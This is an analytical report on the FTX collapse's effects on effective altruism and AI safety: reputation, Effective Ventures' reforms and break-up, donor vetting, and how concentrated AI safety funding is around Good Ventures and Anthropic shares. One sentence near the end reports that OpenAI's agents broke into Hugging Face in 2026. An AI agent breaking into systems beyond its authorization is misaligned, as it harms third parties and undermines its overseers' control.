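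Results among students were similar in the winter after the collapse. Of 233 who had come across effective altruism, only 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what it meant or where they had heard of it. However, a student who thought less of effective altruism because of FTX might not have said so in answer to either question. Asking students directly about their doubts would have been a better test.

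### AI researchers and the EA label

There is much less evidence about AI researchers, and it comes mostly from journalists and people in the movement. Four days after the bankruptcy, Kahn warned that AI safety might suffer along with effective altruism, losing money and putting off talented students. Many researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind belonged to the movement or shared its view of how much AI mattered. Kahn described the split between AI safety and AI ethics as "increasingly entrenched and bitter", and as partly about race and gender, since most prominent safety researchers were white men and the ethics field was more diverse.

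That split was older than FTX, and the collapse mainly gave one side another argument. The warning about students does not seem to have come true, since the SERI MATS training program had far more applicants than places the following summer. Money did become scarce, but funders later gave far more than the Future Fund ever had.

People also became reluctant to use the movement's name, and this change has lasted longer. In the follow-up survey by Moss and colleagues, 31 percent had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its ideas or projects. Another 15 percent had temporarily stopped promoting it entirely, and 6 percent had stopped permanently. Some of this was tactical, since a student group or charity could avoid an awkward conversation about fraud by talking about its own cause. But the survey didn't cover people's reasons for stopping, so it is unclear how much of the change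 was due to FTX.

AI companies gained another reason to keep their distance from effective altruism in November 2023, when OpenAI's board, which included people with ties to the movement, tried and failed to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Many people in the industry blamed the movement. In 2025 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Wired that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism". People with close ties to the movement now call themselves "EA-adjacent" so often that an April Fools' post mocking the habit became one of the Forum's most popular.

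According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Stewardship*, its board was open to other directions while looking for a new chief executive, but under Zach Robinson the Centre chose not to rename itself, break up or close. In the Centre's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), Robinson and his chief of staff describe a collective action problem, in which people benefit from effective altruism's reputation but leave others to defend it. They think the problem is shrinking, and mention an applicant who had been unwilling to put effective altruism on her résumé until she read an April Fools' post.

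The centre's own hiring is slightly firmer evidence than that anecdote. It wanted seven people in its communications team by the end of 2025 and had three. The scandal explains only part of the shortage. Some candidates were nervous about the damaged reputation, but others did not want to build a new team from scratch, and few people had both the skills and the background.

### Did AI safety suffer separately?

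The public became much more worried about AI soon after FTX failed. The Pew Research Center found that 38 percent of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022, and 52 percent in August 2023. The release of ChatGPT is the obvious explanation. Pew asked about AI in daily life, including jobs and privacy, so its figures don't measure how many people feared extinction. But the rise in concern made politicians and journalists more willing to listen to people who did fear it, including those at the Center for AI Safety, which had taken money from FTX.

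The 2025 poll also helps explain why the scandal did not hold the field back. About 62 percent of Americans had heard of OpenAI, nearly four times as many as had heard of FTX. Most people forming an opinion about AI could not have connected it with Bankman-Fried.

AI safety kept its standing within effective altruism. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* found that AI risk and animal welfare were the only causes whose ratings had risen steadily since the EA Survey first asked about them. Ratings for several other causes, including nuclear security and climate change, were at their lowest in 2024.

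None of this rules out harm to the movement's reputation among groups that polls do not cover. Some people in the movement heard that policy staff were unusually alarmed by FTX. This is plausible because a legislator's adviser has more reason than a student to worry about being seen with people who benefited from a fraudster's money. But it is hearsay, and people who work in policy may overestimate how closely others follow effective altruism's troubles.

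### Bankman-Fried in the arguments of 2026

As Anthropic prepared to go public, commentators again raised its link to Bankman-Fried. In *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, published on the conservative site HotAir, Strom (2026) argued that a small circle of effective altruists was largely responsible for fear of AI. Strom pointed out that Bankman-Fried had led an early funding round for Anthropic, donated heavily to Democrats and lobbied for regulation of cryptocurrency. In Strom's view, Dario Amodei was now making much the same case for regulating AI, and the nonprofits supporting him were too close to one another to count as independent.

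Bankman-Fried's investment in Anthropic is a matter of record, but it gave him no vote there, and FTX's executives also gave money to groups that supported Republicans. Bankman-Fried was dishonest, but his support for one kind of regulation is not evidence against another kind. Strom's point about independence is more serious because many AI safety groups share donors and personal ties. Readers can judge that criticism without considering Bankman-Fried, although mentioning him makes it far more memorable.

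Critics on the left have used the same connection to argue that the fraud grew out of the movement's ideas. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026), the philosopher Émile Torres wrote that effective altruism "produced" Bankman-Fried. MacAskill had encouraged him to earn money to give away, and argued in an academic paper that people could do good by working even for "immoral organizations". Although Anthropic had distanced itself from the effective altruism label, Torres called it "basically an EA organization" and worried that its sale of shares would bring the movement billions more.

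MacAskill clearly influenced Bankman-Fried's career. But the argument for earning to give assumes that someone else would do the job anyway. Nobody else would have taken FTX customers' deposits if Bankman-Fried hadn't, so the argument doesn't support the theft. Torres could reply that someone who gets used to excusing harm by its results may also excuse harms that the argument doesn't cover. This is a psychological claim that one case can't settle.

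*How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* (Scharpf, 2026) argues that the movement took credit for older work in development economics. Michael Kremer, Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee were testing aid programs with randomized trials before effective altruism existed, and they won a Nobel Prize for it in 2019. Scharpf, an economist who has founded a social enterprise in Rwanda, also wrote that technology donors used the borrowed idea to excuse reckless ways of getting rich, with Bankman-Fried as the worst example. This second charge is stronger than the first, which has little to do with FTX, because Bankman-Fried's promises to give money away did help him look trustworthy.

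The movement's defenders have mostly answered that Bankman-Fried betrayed its principles. MacAskill wrote in November 2022 that anyone who had committed fraud had "entirely abandoned" them, and cited passages in which he and Toby Ord had warned against doing harm for a greater good. Kahn noted at the time that those warnings relied partly on consequences, namely that bad publicity would hurt the cause more than the harm could help it. A critic can object that this reason does not apply to someone who expects never to be caught. The defense is stronger when it rests on respect for other people's rights.

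Robinson responds that the movement is growing. In early 2025 a journalist told him that they wanted to write that effective altruism was not dead, but lacked the data to prove it. The Centre for Effective Altruism now has that data and expects it to make the movement a harder target for critics. Growth rebuts the claim that FTX killed effective altruism, but it has no bearing on whether the movement's ideas encouraged the fraud.

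Netflix's *The Altruists*, a drama about Bankman-Fried and Caroline Ellison, came out on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Articles explaining effective altruism to new readers followed immediately. Mental Floss' *What Is Effective Altruism?* (2026) used the series to introduce the movement and called Bankman-Fried the movement's former "poster child". The centre had been preparing for the release since at least the start of the year without knowing what tone the series would take. Some viewers will first hear of effective altruism from the series. The 2025 poll found awareness of FTX declining, and it is too early to tell whether the series has reversed that or changed anyone's view of AI safety.

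## Changes in governance and donor checks

After FTX collapsed, Effective Ventures (EV), a pair of charities with some of the closest ties to the FTX Foundation, replaced its boards, rewrote its rules and then began to break itself up. Most of these changes would not have exposed Bankman-Fried's fraud, but several would have reduced the damage when his funding stopped.

### New rules at Effective Ventures

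When FTX failed, neither EV charity had a chief executive. Volunteer board members made the main decisions for about a dozen projects with a combined budget over $100 million. Howie Lempel became interim chief executive of the UK charity in November 2022, and Robinson took the same post at the US charity in January 2023. By October 2024, when Robinson published *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, both boards had turned over completely. Some members could contribute little because they were recused from FTX matters. Others left because of burnout, disagreements with the leadership or, in one case, a claim of misconduct.

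When choosing board members, EV now puts more weight on operational experience and less on philosophy. It also contacts people who have worked with a candidate, not just the references the candidate supplies. Bankman-Fried sat on the US board until 2019, and such checks in 2018 could have reached the people who had just left Alameda.

Robinson concluded that organizations in effective altruism undervalue professional experience, especially in law and finance. Two commenters who had gone through EV's past problems were less sure, because outside experts had done worse than insiders about as often as they had done better. Another commenter replied that experts who arrive after a problem has started are at a disadvantage, so their record is little evidence of how they would do if hired earlier.

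The clearest mistake was that in 2022 some EV projects spent grants that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid. They were in effect using EV's general funds, which nobody had allocated to them. EV has since set rules on when projects may spend money and how many months of funding they must keep in reserve, and the US charity changed its auditor.

Board members now declare their investments, gifts and close relationships when they join, and disclose any conflict of interest before each vote. Robinson worries slightly that members withdraw from too many decisions. Staff must report personal relationships that affect hiring, management or grants.

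EV already had a whistleblowing policy, but some employees may not have known about it. EV made the policy easier to find, named several people to contact and set up anonymous forms that go straight to the boards. These changes should help EV's own staff, but the people who complained about Bankman-Fried in 2018 worked for Alameda, so a policy for EV employees might not have covered them.

EV also checks the background of anyone who gives, or seems likely to give, more than $50,000. Before FTX failed, the Centre for Effective Altruism reportedly used a lower threshold and had donors researched if they gave more than $20,000 a year. More importantly, EV now gives more weight to a donor's character, even without evidence of a crime. It keeps a list of people whose money it won't take, and at least one project decided not to approach a potential donor because of the new process. By October 2024,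 EV had not returned any donations because of these checks.

Robinson doubts the new process would have caught FTX. EV's screening software relies mainly on existing legal investigations and reports of misconduct, so it can easily miss someone the authorities haven't yet investigated. He thinks finding the fraud would have taken at least a financial audit by experts.

### The break-up

The UK trustees of Effective Ventures decided in November 2023 to turn all of its projects into independent organizations. Effective Ventures announced the plan the next month, together with its FTX settlement, and expected it to take one or two years.

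The main reason was shared liability. A lawsuit over one project's donor threatened every project, including those that had never dealt with that donor. Shared liability also made all the projects more cautious. In the first months after the collapse, EV's staff and board members needed central approval for any public statement about FTX, because a careless remark by one project could have cost the others money. Robinson thinks this policy seriously damaged trust and made it harder for people to understand what had happened, though it may have prevented undeserved lawsuits.

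| Project | Left EV |
|---|---|
| Giving What We Can | 31 August 2024 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 15 November 2024 |
| Forethought, a research group | 28 February 2025 |
| 80,000 Hours | 31 March 2025 |
| Non-Trivial, a program for teenagers | 11 April 2025 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism, with EA Funds | Still part of EV in early 2026 |

The first date comes from Giving What We Can and the next four from Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025). The UK charity also sold Wytham Abbey, its event space near Oxford, for £6 million in November 2025, after writing down the property's value by £8.6 million. The charity expects to close in 2026 or later.

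The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) announced in January 2024 that it would leave Effective Ventures (EV), in *CEA is spinning out of Effective Ventures*. Two years later it was the only project left in EV, and it hoped to leave by the middle of 2026. To prepare for independence, it increased its operations team from 5 to 16 people during 2025, partly by taking over staff from EV. Once independent, it will need only one chief executive instead of the two that EV's structure required.

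The new organizations are legally separate but still closely connected. 80,000 Hours (2025) set up two UK entities, one to run its services and the other to handle donations, each with its own board. The board members announced for the services entity include an Open Philanthropy employee and the chief operating officer of the Centre for Effective Altruism, who had been on EV's board. A lawsuit against the centre should no longer threaten 80,000 Hours, but if people in this circle misjudge another donor, both organizations could easily make the same mistake.

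### What the reform group proposed

A small working group looked at reforms for the whole movement in 2023. Wise, Gooen and Donald (2023), in *Project on organizational reforms in EA*, report that Julia Wise interviewed about 20 people in six countries and read nearly all the previous year's posts about reform on the Effective Altruism Forum. The project took about two person-months, and its members regretted first calling it a "taskforce", which made it sound more official than it was.

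The group found few proposals that everyone liked. Often, some thoughtful people considered an idea promising while others expected it to do harm. The group therefore mostly produced advice, which *2023 project on reforms in EA* lists, and left the larger projects to anyone willing to take them on.

| Proposal | What happened |
|---|---|
| Stronger boards | EV replaced both of its boards. The group advised two large organizations that were already reviewing theirs |
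| Conflict-of-interest rules for grantmakers | The group published advice, which grantmakers are free to ignore |
| Better ways to report wrongdoing | The group published a guide, and EV improved its own policy |
| More capacity to investigate suspicious people and organizations | Not adopted by November 2023 |
| Risk management across the movement | Not adopted by November 2023 |
| Shared legal and staffing advice | Not adopted by November 2023 |
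| A full investigation of the movement's links with FTX | Not adopted, and Robinson argued against it in 2024 |

Wise and Gooen (2023) likewise note in *Further possible projects on EA reform* that most of the ideas on their longer list were still available for someone to take up. Most of the reforms that happened were ones a single organization could make on its own. Nobody had clear responsibility or an obvious budget for reforms that needed several organizations to act together.

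Organizations also disagree about how to treat people from FTX. *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026) announced in September that the funding platform had hired Ellison, who had already spent two months helping its users under the name "Carol". Austin Chen argued that Ellison had admitted her faults, worked to get creditors repaid and served her sentence. Those are good reasons to hire her, but the pseudonym is harder to defend because it kept donors and grantees from deciding for themselves whether to deal with someone who had helped run the fraud.

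### What a donor check consists of

Due diligence on a donor means finding out who is giving the money, where it comes from and what risks it carries. In England and Wales, the Charity Commission's *Due diligence monitoring and end use of funds* (2011) calls this principle "know your donor". For a large gift, trustees should confirm the donor's identity, understand the donor's business and be reasonably sure the money is legitimate, but they don't need to identify everyone who puts coins in a collection box. If they find allegations online, they should check how old the allegations are and whether anyone has proved them.

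The commission also lists warning signs. A familiar donor may pay through an unfamiliar company, or ask the charity to pass the money to someone else. Money from countries with looser financial regulation also deserves closer attention. All three signs fit some of FTX's giving. Grants arrived from North Dimension, the Future Fund gave Longview $15 million to distribute, and FTX had its headquarters in the Bahamas. But honest donors who use regranting also ask charities to pass money on, so that sign is a better reason to ask questions than to refuse a gift.

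The commission expects charities to make reasonable inquiries about donations and report their suspicions, but not to establish whether a donation is illegal. In one of its cases, an appeal for medical aid to Iraq accepted large donations connected with improper deals under the United Nations' Oil-for-Food program. The trustees knew about the sanctions on Iraq but didn't ask enough about the source of the money, and the commission found that they had failed in their duties.

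When most of a donor's wealth comes from one young private company, a sensible check covers the company as well as the donor. A charity can ask for the company's audited accounts and the names of its directors, and find out who controls its bank accounts and which other businesses its owner trades with. The charity can also search court records and speak to former colleagues, including some the donor did not suggest.

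Official bodies in Britain don't want charities to refuse money lightly. The code in the Fundraising Regulator's *Responsibilities of those who govern charitable institutions* requires charities to carry out checks in proportion to the gift before accepting it. The Charity Commission's *New guidance for charities facing decisions about donations* (2024) tells trustees to start from a position of accepting donations, then weigh the risks of taking the money against those of refusing it. Trustees should also allow enough time for information to emerge, which can justify a pause.

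According to Civil Society's *Key considerations when deciding whether to accept or refuse a donation*, a charity must refuse money from an illegal source and will probably have to refuse or return a gift that it expects to lead to a valid legal claim. If a charity has already received money it suspects is criminal, trustees should, under the commission's 2011 guidance, keep the money separate, avoid contacting the donor and report it to the police. They should not simply send it back. The Fundraising Regulator also advises charities to record their checks and decisions, which would help them show later that they acted in good faith.

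### How FTX would have done in early 2022

| Check | What a charity could have found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A well-known businessman with a public career | Pass |
| Source of wealth | A fast-growing exchange that professional investors valued at billions of dollars | Pass |
| Criminal charges and regulators' cases | No fraud case, since the SEC and prosecutors acted only after the collapse | Pass |
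| Audited accounts | Auditors had approved them, but gave no opinion on internal controls for 2021 | Pass, with a serious gap |
| Board and senior staff | No working board, risk department or chief financial officer | Alarm |
| Related companies | Bankman-Fried owned about 90 percent of Alameda, a major trader on his own exchange | Alarm |
| Legal status of the foundation | Several paying entities, and universities that could not confirm its charitable status | Minor alarm |
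| Former colleagues | First-hand accounts of dishonesty and poor records at Alameda in 2018 | Alarm |

A basic background check would have found very little. The warning signs were in how Bankman-Fried ran his companies, and a charity could have learned about some of them only by asking FTX or former employees.

The link with Alameda should have worried people most, because it gave Bankman-Fried a way to profit from customers' assets. A charity could have asked who outside FTX had confirmed that the deposits were all there and that Alameda had to put up collateral like everyone else. Bankman-Fried might well have lied, as he did to others, but he could not have produced an honest independent report confirming both points.

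None of this would have proved fraud. Many startups have weak boards and unhappy former employees, and well-known investors had backed FTX. Trustees could reasonably have taken the money under the Charity Commission's approach, which starts from accepting donations. They would have had much less excuse for basing several years of plans on it or publicly vouching for the donor.

### How grantees can limit their losses

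A charity that accepts money from a risky donor can decide how much to rely on it. The simplest rule is to spend only money it has already received. A student who leaves a job or starts a degree because of a promised grant takes the same risk as EV's projects did, usually with fewer savings.

Being paid up front protects a grantee if the donor later fails to pay, but exposes it to a larger clawback. Suppose a donor promises a charity $400,000 for two years' work and goes bankrupt after six months, by which time the charity has spent $100,000. If the donor paid everything at the start, the charity has $300,000 left and could face a claim for $400,000. If the donor paid only for the first six months, the charity has nothing left and could face a claim for $100,000. If the estate recovered everything the donor had paid, the charity would be $100,000 short in either case.

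Payment up front is still better for a careful grantee, which has cash while it gets legal advice and can keep whatever the estate doesn't claim. A grantee loses that advantage if it hires quickly because it has money in the bank.

A charity that receives a very large gift can spread its spending over several years. The usual federal period for undoing a gift is two years, so a charity that spends a quarter of a $2 million gift each year still has half of it when that period ends. State law can allow older gifts to be undone, but the risk falls with time. Spreading out the spending also slows the work, which matters a good deal to people who think advanced AI is only a few years away.

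Separate legal entities help if they exist before the gift arrives. If Lightcone had been a separate charity and had received its FTX money directly, the estate would have had much less reason to sue CFAR, Lightcone's fiscal sponsor. Moving the money to a new company after the donor fails would not work, because the estate can pursue later recipients who knew about the problem.

Good records save time and legal fees. After FTX collapsed, EV struggled to establish how much FTX money it held. Its staff had to work out which of its two charities had each sum, which payers counted as part of FTX and how much the charities had already spent. They could have answered most of these questions if EV had kept a separate account or ledger for each large donor. Cryptocurrency donations can also lose value before a charity spends them, so EV's UK charity sells them as soon as they arrive.

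### When 60 percent of the income disappears

Reserves give a charity time to find new donors or close in an orderly way. Suppose a charity receives and spends $100,000 a month, and $60,000 of its income comes from one donor. If that donor disappears, the charity runs a deficit of $60,000 a month. A reserve of $300,000, enough for three months' costs, would last five months because the other donors are still giving. In general, if nothing else changes, the number of months a reserve lasts is the number of months' costs it covers divided by the share of income lost (here, 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5).

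If the charity cuts its costs by 30 percent after two months, its losses fall to $30,000 a month. It may also need to set aside $360,000, the donor's last six months of gifts, in case the donor's creditors want the money back.

| Reserve | No cuts | Costs cut after two months | Costs cut, and $360,000 set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 (3 months' costs) | 5 months | 8 months | Not enough to set aside the full sum |
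| $600,000 (6 months' costs) | 10 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| $1.2 million (12 months' costs) | 20 months | 38 months | 26 months |

Early cuts help more than their size suggests, since a 30 percent cut in spending halves the monthly loss. The clawback does the most damage. If a charity with six months' costs in reserve has to set aside more than half of that money, the rest lasts about as long as a grantmaker might take to decide on a large application.

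A charity must also be free to use its reserves. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) aims to hold at least six months' operating costs in net current assets, and in June 2025 it had about £11.7 million, or 12 months' worth. But its free reserves, which neither donors nor trustees had earmarked, were £62,563, or about two days' costs. A year earlier they had been negative £1.3 million. The charity could keep running for longer than two days because earmarked money could still pay for the work it was meant for, but it could not freely use one project's restricted donations to rescue another.

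### Objections to more checks

Small charities can't audit billionaires because they lack the staff and bargaining power, and a donor who dislikes their questions can give the money to somebody else. This is a strong argument against expecting every charity to detect fraud, but some useful questions take little effort, such as emailing to ask who sits on a company's board. A refusal to answer also gives the charity some information, although many honest people value their privacy.

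Checks also slow down good work, and the Future Fund could not have approved a grant within 24 hours if each one had needed a long investigation. But a donor needs checking only once, perhaps with a yearly update, so someone could have examined FTX before the fund opened without delaying any grants.

Checks on donors can also be too strict. If charities refused everyone with a weak board or angry former colleagues, they would lose donations from many honest founders. Robinson notes that some of the private information EV receives about donors is of low or unclear quality. A worrying result should therefore usually lead a charity to ask more questions or rely less on the money, and only sometimes to refuse it.

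Individual grantees have the best case for being excused from checking donors. A student with a $20,000 grant could spend much of it on one day of a lawyer's time and still learn nothing about FTX's bank accounts. It makes more sense to expect the fund to do the checks, since its staff know the donor and can ask questions on behalf of every grantee. But the donor pays for the fund, so an outside reviewer who reports to someone else would have less reason than the staff to overlook a problem.

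Investigating a donor costs each grantee little when many share the expense. EV's legal fees for the Mintz investigation and related work came to more than $750,000. Spending the same amount to investigate FTX in advance would have used about 0.6 percent of what the Future Fund had granted by June 2022. The investigation might not have uncovered the theft, since FTX could have refused access or deceived the reviewers, but a refusal would have been useful information for grantees.

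### Proposals for shared vetting

The longer list of reforms that Wise and Gooen drew up with Sam Donald of Open Philanthropy includes a project to monitor risks that affect several organizations at once. It also includes a proposal to give staff, donors and partners more information about the organizations they deal with.

Applied to donors, these ideas could lead to a small office that examines anyone planning to give more than a certain amount across the field. It could ask every large donor for the same documents and tell charities which ones it had seen. Each charity would still decide whether to take the money. Reporting facts, such as whether an auditor had tested a company's controls, would carry less legal risk than circulating opinions about someone's honesty.

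A shared office for vetting donors could create a false sense of security, because one mistaken approval would mislead every charity that relied on it. The office would also need funding, and in 2022 the obvious donors would have included Bankman-Fried. Small fees from many charities would make it more independent, though the charities most eager for a donor's money might not welcome bad news about that donor.

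EV's break-up makes such an office more useful. When about a dozen projects belonged to EV, its central staff could check a donor once and keep a single list of people to avoid. Robinson expects independent projects to find it easier to manage their own lists, partly because fundraisers at EV did not always know who was on the central list. But each project must now vet donors itself, and may never hear about a warning that another project received.

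## Dependence on a few donors since FTX

AI safety still gets more than half of its philanthropic money through one funder. Open Philanthropy provided about 62 percent in 2022, and about 72 percent in 2025 under its new name, Coefficient Giving. Other funders plan to give much more in 2026, which would lower Coefficient's share, but the next large source of money depends heavily on Anthropic's share price.

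### Shares and a concentration index

A simple way to measure concentration is to square each funder's share of total funding and add the squares. Economists call this the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and use it to judge whether a few companies dominate a market. A field with one funder scores 1, and one with four equal funders scores 0.25.

For 2022, *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* gives $73 million from Open Philanthropy, $32 million from the Future Fund, $7 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $5 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. The index is therefore 0.624² + 0.274² + 0.060² + 0.043², or about 0.47. The 2025 and 2026 figures below come from Manifund's estimates.

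| Funder | 2022 | 2022 without FTX | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | 62% | 86% | 72% | 56% |
| Future Fund | 27% | – | – | – |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 6% | 8% | 6% | 2% |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 4% | 6% | 1% | no figure |
| Longview Philanthropy | not counted | not counted | 11% | 20% |
| OpenAI Foundation | – | – | 0% | 14% |
| Macroscopic | not counted | not counted | 5% | 6% |
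| Others | not counted | not counted | 5% | 3% |
| **Index** | **0.47** | **0.75** | **0.54** | **0.38** |

Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same score. By this measure, the field had the equivalent of 2.1 funders in 2022 and 1.9 in 2025, and would have 2.6 in 2026.

The apparent rise in concentration between 2022 and 2025 may not be real. The 2022 count leaves out smaller funders and includes FTX grants that never arrived. It may also miss much of Open Philanthropy's giving. McAleese counted $64 million from Open Philanthropy for 2024, but Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts that year's commitments at $168 million. If Open Philanthropy's 2022 figure was too low by the same proportion, the index for that year was about 0.68, and concentration has fallen since.

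A single funder can also distribute money from several donors. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025, and over $200 million of it came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. If outside donors also supplied a fifth of its AI money, Good Ventures' share of the 2025 total was about 58 percent and the index was around 0.35. The data are too rough to show whether the field became more or less concentrated between 2022 and 2025, but under all of these estimates, Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune paid for more than half of the grants.

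### Why losing FTX first increased the dependence

Open Philanthropy's share of the 2022 total rises from 62 to 86 percent if the Future Fund is excluded, even though the amount it gave stays the same. Many stranded grantees then applied to Open Philanthropy, and organizations that had planned on two large funders now had one.

This effect was brief in the annual figures. Based on McAleese's counts for the three main funders, the index returned to 0.47 in 2023, partly because Tallinn's fund gave more, but also because Open Philanthropy cut its AI grants by more than a third. The index improves when the largest donor gives less, even though this doesn't provide more money for grantees.

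### A solvent donor can leave too

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of areas, which made up less than 5 percent of its annual giving and less than 10 percent of any one program. It had expanded quickly and found that each new area took up its leaders' time and energy. Good Ventures, not Open Philanthropy's staff, made this decision, and it acknowledged that it was probably giving up significant opportunities to do good.

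It did not publish a list of the areas. A commenter on *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures* listed the ones they knew of: wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, gene editing, and digital minds (the question of whether AI systems could matter morally). Moskovitz explained in the same discussion that, besides providing money, a funder of unusual causes has to understand them and defend them to other people. Moskovitz was still unconvinced about insect welfare after a long time, for example, and wanted somebody who felt strongly about it to "take the wheel".

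Lightcone lost its support as well. According to Lightcone Infrastructure, Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to fund projects involved in almost any "rationality community building", or bringing together people interested in clear reasoning. Habryka wrote that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still thought LessWrong was well worth funding, so the grantmakers' good opinion had not protected it. Tallinn's fund could not easily make up the difference, partly because about half of its grant recommenders usually had to stay out of decisions about Lightcone, many because they were friends with its staff.

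A cut of 5 percent can remove most of the money from a small field. Someone at Rethink Priorities wrote, in an answer to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, that funding for farmed invertebrates and wild animals had supported much of its work for the previous 18 months. The Navigation Fund, another foundation, agreed to fund the insect work through 2026, but other projects had no secure replacement funding.

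This was still a much gentler exit than FTX's. Good Ventures told the affected grantees before it told the public, kept funding most of its areas, and had no creditors who could reclaim past grants. In October 2025 it became open again to grants on digital minds, and to funding more AI policy groups on the political right. Moskovitz is also among the first donors to Habryka's Lightcone Commons.

Berger called such heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk" when he announced the 2024 cuts. Habryka blamed Open Philanthropy for much of this reliance, saying its staff had discouraged work on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed, which he had hoped would attract other donors. A commenter replied that Tallinn already funded both, so money from Open Philanthropy would have made them less independent. Habryka answered that he had asked only for development and running costs. Moskovitz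 accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time, and recalled that "it felt like plurality was happening" when FTX appeared.

### Attempts to broaden support

Longview has grown fastest among the existing alternatives. It directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, according to Manifund. The running total on Longview's website rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, planned to give up to $100 million in 2026, up from about $30 million. JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, started the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2023 to fill urgent gaps, and it has raised $30 million from several donors.

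Most of the forecast drop in concentration comes from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Manifund expects it to give about $250 million to AI safety in 2026, after nothing in 2025. Without that money, the forecast index for 2026 would be 0.48 instead of 0.38. Manifund also notes that the other big funders have been in the field a long time, so public interest in AI has not yet brought in many new donors.

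Coefficient Giving has tried to find more donors. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says its team was advising more than 20 people who gave significant amounts to AI safety, and invites anyone giving at least $250,000 a year to get in touch. It argues that policy groups especially need varied support, since a conservative group benefits from having recognizably conservative donors. Many grantees also want to get only a minority of their money from any one source, so a dollar from a new donor can let them accept another dollar from Good Ventures.

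This makes grantees safer if Moskovitz and Tuna lose money or interest. It protects them less from mistakes in judgment, because donors who take the same advice tend to make the same mistakes. Coefficient Giving admits it was slow to expand technical safety research, and says it was glad that Zhang's fund was already making independent grants there.

Small donors give too little to replace a foundation across the whole field. McAleese estimated that members of Giving What We Can contribute about $1 million a year to AI safety. But small donors can make a difference to a single organization. Lightcone had around $200,000 in the bank when it asked the public for about $3 million in late 2024, and donations roughly covered its net costs the following year.

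Government money is larger but harder to count. Britain's research funding agency announced £117 million in 2022 for training centers expected to support at least 500 doctoral students in AI, but trustworthy AI was just one of many subjects. McAleese estimates that academic funding adds between $220,000 and $64 million a year to AI safety, depending on what counts. Some government funding isn't independent of private donors, since Open Philanthropy paid for part of the US National Science Foundation's safety program.

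### Anthropic's money compared with FTX's

Anthropic's stock market debut could bring in far more than all of these efforts. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company has also promised 5 percent of its shares, about $75 billion at its $1.5 trillion offering valuation, to a new Public Benefit Fund. That promise is subject to stockholder approval, and the board may add 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026).

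Nobody has said how much of this will go to AI safety. Anthropic has suggested that its fund might make large gifts to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, and has given AI's effects on workers as an example of a problem the fund could address.

The source of the money is much more transparent than FTX's. Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and had to publish its finances before listing, whereas Bankman-Fried was secretly spending customers' deposits. But Sataua (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that Anthropic's filing describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable, and leaves the timing and recipients open. A charity would therefore be unwise to treat the pledges as income.

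Anthropic's shares are also easier to sell than FTX's tokens and private stock, though holders cannot sell them all at once. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders' pledge is larger than the amount Anthropic raised in its offering, so they would probably need years to sell that much without pushing down the price.

There are more independent donors this time. The FTX Foundation had four major donors, all from two linked companies, while Anthropic has seven founders and about 5,300 employees, and it matches their gifts of shares. If one donor loses interest, the others can continue. But many may use the same adviser. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, calls Coefficient Giving a favorite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new money. Berger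 told Smith that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that he had basically no idea how much these donors would bring.

All of these givers depend on one share price, which the concentration index does not capture. If the founders gave away a tenth of their pledge each year and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $1.12 billion a year, or $160 million from each founder. Adding this to the 2026 forecast would lower the index from 0.38 to 0.16 if the founders count as seven donors, but only to 0.29 if they count as one. The 0.29 figure is better for judging the risk of a crash. If Anthropic's shares fell by 80 percent, the $1.12 billion would shrink to $224 million, and employees' gifts and the Public Benefit Fund would shrink too. Donors could reduce this risk by selling shares early and holding other investments until they give the money away.

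Conflicts of interest are a bigger problem than they were with FTX, because AI safety groups judge AI companies but had no role in judging a cryptocurrency exchange. After OpenAI's agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help investigate. Redwood had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that if more of this money comes from AI shares, a fall in their price will cut the budget for checking AI systems just when checks matter more.

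That depends on why the price falls. A serious accident would make checks more urgent, but slower progress might make them less so. The conflict also exists while prices are rising. A group whose donors own Anthropic shares could cost them money by publishing a damaging report on Anthropic, and a damaging report on OpenAI could look like a favor to Anthropic. Moskovitz and Tuna, who invested early in Anthropic, moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, but the nonprofit will still have more to give if Anthropic does well. Anthropic's founders could each give away 98 percent of their shares and still help control a majority of the votes on most shareholder matters.

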